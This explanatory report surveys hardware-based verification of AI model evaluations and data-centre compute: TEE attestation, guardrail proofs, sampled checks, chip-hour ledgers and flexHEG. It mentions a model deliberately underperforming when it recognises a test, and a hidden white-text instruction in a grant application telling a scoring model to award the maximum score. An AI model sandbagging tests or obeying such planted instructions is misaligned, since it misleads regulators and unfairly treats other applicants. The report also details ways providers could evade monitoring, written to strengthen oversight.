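Chantasantitam and colleagues benchmarked that overhead on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. Their framework covers dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantisation, evaluation and inference. For each task, a measured program hashes the inputs and outputs, then requests a report that covers these hashes, the task's name, a challenge from whoever requested the run, and the GPU's own attestation. For an evaluation like E, the hashes cover the model, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can read), the test data and the score.

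The overhead depends on how much work each attestation covers. Evaluating Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73 when the test data fitted in protected memory. Answering a single prompt took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, because the program spent about 27 seconds on hashing, mostly of the 15-gigabyte model. The paper reports this overhead as 66% of the total time, which means the run took three times as long as it did without hashing. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, since the program needed to hash the model only once. All the baselines already ran inside TDX, so these slowdowns come on top of a loss like the one NVIDIA measured.

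Large datasets need a different kind of hash. A training set may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from a disk that the provider controls, usually in random order. The program has to hash each record as it reads it, but an ordinary running hash would give a different value for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which multiplies the records' hashes together:

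MSH(D) = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Suppose q is 101 and three records hash to 7, 12 and 5. Their product is 420, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by q, regardless of the order in which the program reads the records. If the provider replaces the second record with one that hashes to 9, the remainder becomes 12. Each hash also includes the position the program asked for, so supplying record 3 instead of record 2 changes the result too. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime for q.

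The method adds about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. This added 24 minutes to a training run of nearly seven hours, but it lengthened a simple count of word statistics from 332 minutes to 577. The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once, which suits E because it should use every question in D.

The researchers modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on protocols, and proved that an accepted report must come from the stated task and inputs. The proof assumes sound hardware and excludes physical attacks and side channels. It also represents the task as an abstract function, so it would hold even if E graded every answer wrongly.

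### Guardrails and grant applications

The same kind of binding can show that an AI agent ran with a guardrail, which is safety software that screens what an AI model receives and produces. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that places an open-source guardrail inside a measured wrapper program, which loads a developer's private agent as the secret input. Every message to and from the agent's model passes through the wrapper. A user who receives an answer can check that this wrapper produced it, without seeing how the agent works.

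The researchers tested the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. They made ten changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the attestation and 100 to the answer, and the checks caught all of them. Screening and answering took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE, and producing each attestation took another tenth of a second. The rented machine was cheap at $0.19 an hour, but that was 18.5 times the price of the smallest machine that could run the agent unprotected.

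The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Llama Guard 3, the safety model in the test, caught only 54% of the unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it. The paper therefore warns against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

The enclave also did not contain the agent's model, GPT-5.1, or Llama Guard 3. Both ran on an outside service. The attestation could show that the wrapper was built to send text to a particular service and act on the reply, but not which model that service ran. In the version built for the messaging app Telegram, the signed data left out the user's question, so somebody could present a genuine "no" as the answer to a different question.

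Bicakci applies attestation to funding agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to hide the model and scoring rubric so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, while a rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it declared. The proposed record contains the output, the time, the attestation report, the measurement of the model and rubric, and hashes of the original application, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output. A key created inside the TEE signs the record. An appeal board could then confirm that nobody changed the application or the score. The proposal is a design, with no prototype or measurements.

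### Checking samples of the computation

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a method for models that do not fit into a TEE, or that run on chips without one. Their system, AFTUNE, leaves the main computation on ordinary hardware and uses a TEE only to check parts of it afterwards. For inference it works like this:

1. The provider commits to a hash of the model's weights.
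2. While answering a prompt, it stores the values that pass between groups of the model's layers and sends their hashes to the client.
3. The client then chooses which groups to check. The provider could not have known the choice when it sent the hashes.
4. A TEE on the provider's side loads the weights for those groups, repeats their part of the calculation and compares the results. The client never sees the weights.

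Fine-tuning works similarly, with blocks that cover several layers and several training steps. If the provider has falsified k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of them at random, the chance of detection is roughly

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them false, a 1% sample would expose the fraud about 65% of the time.

For E, suppose the provider falsifies M's answers to 50 of the 500 questions. If the regulator picks 25 questions and has the TEE check every group of layers for each, it has about a 93% chance of catching at least one false answer. With five false answers, the chance drops to about 23%, but five answers can change S by no more than one percentage point. Sampling is therefore good enough unless S is very close to the limit, in which case the regulator can check every question.

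For the two language models tested, AFTUNE made inference 4% to 15% slower and fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples also required the provider to store 131 to 201 gigabytes of intermediate values.

The main difficulty with checking inference is rounding. A GPU and a TEE's processor round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the tolerance would have to be so wide that a provider could change an answer and stay within it. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking inference, which is demanding given that the model in NVIDIA's test ran at 8 bits. They add that a provider answering customers in real time would rarely have time to calculate such a subtle change, but an evaluation that runs overnight could allow enough time.

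The five designs support different claims:

| Design | What a valid record supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | A certain test ran on a certain model, and gave a certain result if the signature covers it | Whether a quantised model stands in fairly for the full one |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A certain task turned these inputs into this output on an attested CPU and GPU | Whether the task's code is correct |
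| *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* | A certain guardrail program handled the answer | Whether the answer is safe, and what outside services ran |
| Jin and colleagues | The sampled parts of the computation follow from the committed weights and data | The parts that nobody sampled |
| Bicakci | A certain model and rubric processed a certain text | Whether the score is fair |

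### When the record is true and the claim is false

The provider's claim about M can be misleading even if all of these records are accurate. The simplest cause is a mistake in E. In the MMLU test by Schnabl and colleagues, the program asked for a single letter, but the model sometimes replied with something else. The score was 51.4% if those replies counted as wrong and 57.4% if the program ignored them, and the hardware would sign either score. In a test of dangerous knowledge, marking badly formatted answers as wrong makes a model look safer than it is. The program also skipped any prompt that was too long for the model, so a test could lose questions without any change to the dataset. The regulator should check E for such rules, and try it first on a public model whose score it already knows.

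Some mistakes in E could undermine the attestation itself. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* warns that an agent loaded after the measurement might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. M is also loaded after the measurement, and some model files can contain code, so E should accept only files that contain only numbers.

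The inputs can be misleading even if their hashes match. A grant applicant could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award the maximum score. The record would correctly show that the approved model read the applicant's file and gave it a high score. Bicakci would strip out hidden text and log anything suspicious before the model reads the application, but concedes that no set of rules will catch every trick. The agency does this clean-up outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat it on the original file to confirm it was done properly.

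A provider could similarly give M a standing instruction to answer questions about weapons badly. The regulator would notice this, because the instruction is part of c. A developer could instead train M to fail such questions, or M might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, a problem that Schnabl and colleagues also mention. The hash would then correctly identify M, but the test would understate what M can do. An attested record of M's fine-tuning, of the kind Chantasantitam and colleagues describe, could show which data the developer used in the last round of training, but the regulator would still have to inspect that data.

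E may also fail to measure what people take it to measure. The 16-bit Llama model scored 58.9% on MMLU without worked examples in the prompts, while its published score with five examples is 66.7%. Both scores are accurate, but the lower one understates what the model can do when prompted well. *Beyond Training* describes how repeated sampling, longer reasoning and access to tools can draw further abilities out of the same weights. S is therefore M's score under the settings c, and it supports a claim about how dangerous M is only if E elicits dangerous help about as thoroughly as a determined user would.

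Finally, the model that customers use later may differ from the one that E tested. The inference protocol by Schnabl and colleagues addresses this by having each serving machine compare its model's hash with the audited model's hash. This works only if every machine that serves the model has a TEE and every user's software checks the attestation. A matching hash also doesn't cover standing instructions or tools that the provider adds. The regulator could occasionally pose as an ordinary customer and compare the attested model and settings with those in E's report.

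### Which services outsiders can check today

For most commercial AI services, nobody outside the company can run such a check. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user today cannot confirm that an answer came from the model the developer names rather than a substitute chosen to save money. Anthropic is working on a remedy that needs no TEE, in which the provider would commit to a model and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. This currently takes far more computation than attestation.

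Several smaller companies already sell attested inference. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, and Tinfoil is another. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. The market is still tiny. On OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, the providers that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens processed each day.

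0G (2026), a company that runs models on machines belonging to many independent operators, announced in March that it signs every answer. Each machine creates a signing key inside its TEE at start-up, and the CPU and GPU reports authenticate the public key. The machine can then sign answers without requesting a new report each time, and users can download the reports. The signature identifies the model only if the measured software also checks the weights. 0G's claim that its design makes unauthorised access physically impossible is too strong, because researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys, and 0G's operators have physical access to their machines.

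Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own copy of a model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the service so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Until then, an outsider could verify a measurement of the software but could not find out what the software does.

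Attested services can also have security problems. The security researcher HD Moore recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Someone did, and OpenRouter disconnected three providers. Miller writes that Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference, was apparently among them. A prompt can leak before it reaches the TEE or through a fault in the attested software, so this doesn't show that anyone broke Phala's hardware protection. Checking only that the attestation was valid would not have protected a customer from either kind of leak.

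## Claims about everything a data centre did

Even with a valid report for every workload that the provider declared last month, the regulator can't conclude that the provider ran nothing else. Each report covers one confidential virtual machine, and Gloria Z points out that the provider's hypervisor could start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model and no monitoring. Because the hardware isolates the two, measured software in the first cannot detect the second. The provider could also run a machine with its protection switched off, which would produce no report.

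A regulator enforcing a limit on training needs to know that no run exceeded the limit, so it has to account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done.

### How much 1% can hide

Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Declared workloads seem to occupy every chip, but 1% of the computing goes elsewhere:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

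At that rate, the provider reaches 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. MIRI, the research institute whose fellowship produced the essay, has proposed a treaty that would limit a single training run to 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a tenth of the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and less than twice what it took to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022.

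The answer depends heavily on the data centre's size. With 100,000 GPUs and the same hidden 1%, the provider would reach the limit in under 12 days. To be sure that a secret run stayed below 10²⁴ for a year, the regulator would have to account for all but 0.3% of the computing in the smaller data centre and all but 0.03% in the larger one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes in detail how such accounting might work, but for larger violations. It defines large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, whereas the hidden 1% in Gloria Z's example is only 100 chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think some of their methods might also catch smaller uses, but they don't promise it. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ would therefore need finer accounting than their plan is designed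 to provide.

### Workload certificates

In an ordinary attestation, software in the virtual machine asks for a report. Baker and colleagues would instead have the machine produce a certificate for every workload, whether or not the provider wants one. This relies on secure boot, a start-up process that refuses to run firmware or an operating system without an approved signature. If the provider cannot disable secure boot unnoticed, the same trusted system software is always present and can examine each job as follows:

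1. The provider loads the job with a declaration in a fixed format. It states whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. The code that the provider loads serves as its declaration of the code.
2. The system software checks that the model and data are where the provider says they are, by analysing the code and the movement of data. During training, for example, the chips regularly exchange and combine values to update the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in those exchanges.
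3. The system software checks that the model, data and code have the required properties. It could run a safety test such as E, or confirm that the provider's own code ran it and certify the score.
4. It signs a certificate of the results.

The second step is the hardest. A provider could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as simulation output, or generate training data inside the cluster instead of bringing it in. The system software therefore cannot simply treat whatever enters the cluster as data and whatever leaves it as the model. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises among the main open problems.

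The system software could sign a log for later analysis instead of doing all this checking itself. The analysis could run in a TEE or on a small cluster that both sides guard, and it would release little more than a pass or a fail.

A provider could also add uncertified chips to a cluster and use them for the undeclared work. To prevent this, each chip could check its neighbours' certificates before exchanging data with them, or the controlling CPU could list the identity of every chip in the workload certificate.

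That leaves the simplest way to cheat, which is to delete a certificate. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to expose this:

| Method | What reveals a missing certificate | Hardware needed | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure counter | The chip's signed count is higher than the number of certificates received | Storage whose value can only go up, such as microscopic fuses that the chip burns | Some devices keep a similar number to block old firmware, but a counter for workloads is only a proposal |
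| Continuously powered memory | The chip still holds every certificate since it started, and can show that it has not restarted | Ordinary memory, constant power, and trusted software that logs the time since start-up or keeps a password from the regulator | The memory does, but the trusted software does not |
| Compute accounting | The certificates explain fewer chip-hours than the chips supplied | A reliable measure of the computing in each job, and an independent count of chips | In part: NVIDIA's H100 counts operations, but its counters were built for debugging and could be tampered with |
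| Offline licensing | The chip slows down unless the regulator confirms that it has received the latest certificates | A licence check that the provider cannot remove | Not for this purpose, though Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features by licence |

The regulator would send a nonce when asking for the count or the stored certificates. Memory is the weakest of the four in practice, because a restart erases it and some security fixes require a restart. The provider would have to hand over its certificates before each restart. In the licensing scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance.

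All four depend on secure boot, which has a poor record. Owners can often turn it off, and attackers have found ways round manufacturers' attempts to prevent this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common physical attack. The attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the replacement.

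### A ledger of chip-hours

Compute accounting can reveal that a job is missing even if nobody finds the job. The regulator adds up the chip-hours that the declared workloads explain and compares the total with the hours that the chips were available. Take two data centres, each with 1,000 GPUs, over a month of 30 days:

| Chip-hours | First data centre | Second data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 400,000 | 400,000 |
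| Inference for customers | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Evaluations, including E | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Confirmed idle time | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| **Explained** | **720,000** | **684,000** |
| **Available** (1,000 × 24 × 30) | **720,000** | **720,000** |
| **Unexplained** | **0** | **36,000** |

The second provider has failed to explain 5% of its computing, equivalent to 50 chips running all month. The regulator doesn't know what that computing was used for, but it has a reason to ask the provider.

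A dishonest provider would try to close this gap by exaggerating a declared job. Baker and colleagues calculate the hours that a job explains as

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the training run required 7.2 × 10²³ operations and each chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour at its peak. At 50% utilisation, which is common in training, the run explains 400,000 chip-hours. If the provider says it achieved only 46%, the run explains about 435,000, and almost the whole gap disappears.

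The regulator could not dismiss 46% as implausible, because utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the code. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that it assume an efficient figure regardless of what the provider reports. An honest provider with inefficient code could not then account for all its hours, so they also suggest that the regulator help such providers improve. To do this, the regulator would need to know nearly as much about running large models as the companies it was checking.

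The provider could also declare the same job twice, or pad its code with calculations it never performed. The regulator can search for near-duplicates fairly easily. Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to deal with.

A ledger covers only the chips that the regulator knows about, and even if every ledger balances, the total amount of computation can still be illegal. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer splits BLOOM's training into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If the developer spread these over several providers, each provider would see only small, properly declared jobs, so providers would have to share information to detect the training run. To detect secret data centres, Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from factory to destruction, inspections, and protection for whistleblowers. Large projects are hard to keep secret because they involve many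 people. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited more than 1,200 for Gemini, but a run on 100 hidden chips would need far fewer.

### Evidence from outside the chips

If the regulator doesn't trust the chips' own counters, it can attach its own instruments. Electricity meters on each server can show roughly when the chips were working, which is enough to check most of the idle time in the ledger. Working out the number of operations is more difficult. In principle,

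operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

where P is the power drawn and e is the number of operations per unit of energy. But e depends on the type of calculation, the amount of memory traffic, the clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which by itself is as large as the share of computing that Gloria Z's provider was hiding. Ansari considers power monitoring deployable now for coarse detection, but found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

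Network taps would copy some of the data that passes between servers or chips, for the regulator to compare with the declared workload. Tapping the links between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Links between servers are easier to reach, but they carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so a tap could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

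Taps also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts the traffic they record. The provider could release the keys to a guarded analysis machine, or turn the encryption off in normal operation. Turning it off would give the regulator evidence about the whole data centre, but would remove some of the protection that makes a report on E credible.

A regulator can test whether the declared jobs were real by re-running samples of them. The developer saves its model at intervals during training. The regulator picks two consecutive saved versions at random, repeats the training between them on a trusted cluster and checks that the result is approximately the same. A dishonest developer might join pieces of different training runs into one false history. Random sampling would probably miss this, because the errors would appear only at the joins. A better defence is to run tests that need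 little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The regulator can also require the training data to be in a random order, which defeats attacks that depend on a carefully chosen order. That rule doesn't work for training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

Re-running can expose an invented entry in the ledger but cannot reveal a job that was never declared. Gloria Z suggests adding surprise challenges. The regulator would demand a quick calculation using weights that are supposed to be in a GPU's memory, and a GPU busy with another model could not load them in time. A dishonest provider would then have to keep its false account consistent with the power readings, network samples, re-run jobs and challenges.

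### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Attested software makes workload records harder to fake, but Petrie and Aarne note that it does not stop a developer from running other software that keeps no record. As a remedy, they propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which adds a second processor to the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would observe the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip, and ideally all of them would have to pass through it. A secure enclosure would surround both chips. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

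*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that issues signed "receipts" for intermediate results. Suppose three devices contribute 3 × 10²⁰, 2 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ operations to a model. Their guarantee processors can add these up to 9 × 10²⁰, then issue a final receipt showing only that the model took less than the limit of 10²¹ operations. The regulator learns that the model is under the limit without learning anything about how the developer built it.

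Receipts could also support a claim that a provider did not contribute to a forbidden training run. The provider would show that none of its workloads were part of the run and that those workloads, together with idle time, accounted for the full capacity of its chips. This is the same method as the ledger, but with a separate processor measuring the entries.

The guarantee processor cannot detect what happens to results elsewhere. A developer could train several smaller networks, each under the limit, then combine them into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable network. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model and would set the limits lower to allow for them.

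Building the second processor into new chips would be the most secure option but also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for frontier work. A chip maker that started when they published in April 2025 would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also looked at modifying existing machines. The most promising part to replace is the network card, because it already handles the traffic between servers and data-centre operators can buy it from another manufacturer.

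### How close any of this is

Baker and colleagues expect that providers will be able to get round both the on-chip and the external methods until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices don't exist and others have never faced a determined attacker. They report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. A flaw in the silicon may require replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are the closest to ready because they need no new technology, though it is unclear how well they would work.

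Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they think early versions may have to compromise on security and that very strong physical protection could take several years.

In April 2026, Ansari rated workload attestation, on-chip metering, flexHEG receipts and proofs of how a model was trained as "requires R&D". He cited an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and a further 4 years to deploy widely.

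*Beyond Training*, a September paper, finds that 15 of its 20 mechanisms for governing inference rest on technology that major companies already have in production. But it finds that these mechanisms are ready only if the company serving the model cooperates. A regulator looking for undeclared workloads cannot assume that cooperation. The paper also rates none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state.

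### Surveillance and control

A system that accounts for every operation in a data centre could also reveal a lot about the data centre's users to a government. Ansari warns that such monitoring could expose commercial secrets, and that governments or established AI firms could use control over computing to suppress academic and open-source research. The meters can also leak information. Gloria Z cites CounterSEVeillance, an attack that uses a processor's performance counters to recover secrets from protected virtual machines.

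Licensing adds more direct control, because the issuer can shut the chips down by withholding licences. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that gives this power to the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide scheme would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose publishing the designs and requiring several major states to approve any new rule. Licensed chips could also keep a basic set of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters, that no authority could withdraw. Alternatively, the chips could verify claims without enforcing anything. The researchers argue that this would give states no coercive power they lack today, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The second point understates the risk, because a steady supply of receipts would cost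 far less than spying on every data centre. Limiting what each receipt reveals is therefore very important.

Firmware updates are another weak point. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed new firmware, say every three months. This would fix security flaws quickly, but whoever approved the firmware could later add a reporting requirement or an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could technically restrict what an update contains. They think the best choice for people worried about abuse is probably a device that only verifies claims and never forces an update.

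Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large clusters and require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a form of licensing in which the regulator could see which chips were running but could not stop any of them. A few of the provider's own chips would issue the licences, and the regulator would monitor all communication with them.

A regulator that only wants complete declarations from known data centres could use secure counters and a ledger, neither of which can disable chips. The case for licensing is stronger if the regulator also fears secret data centres, because licensing is the only one of the four methods that would disable chips the regulator had never found.
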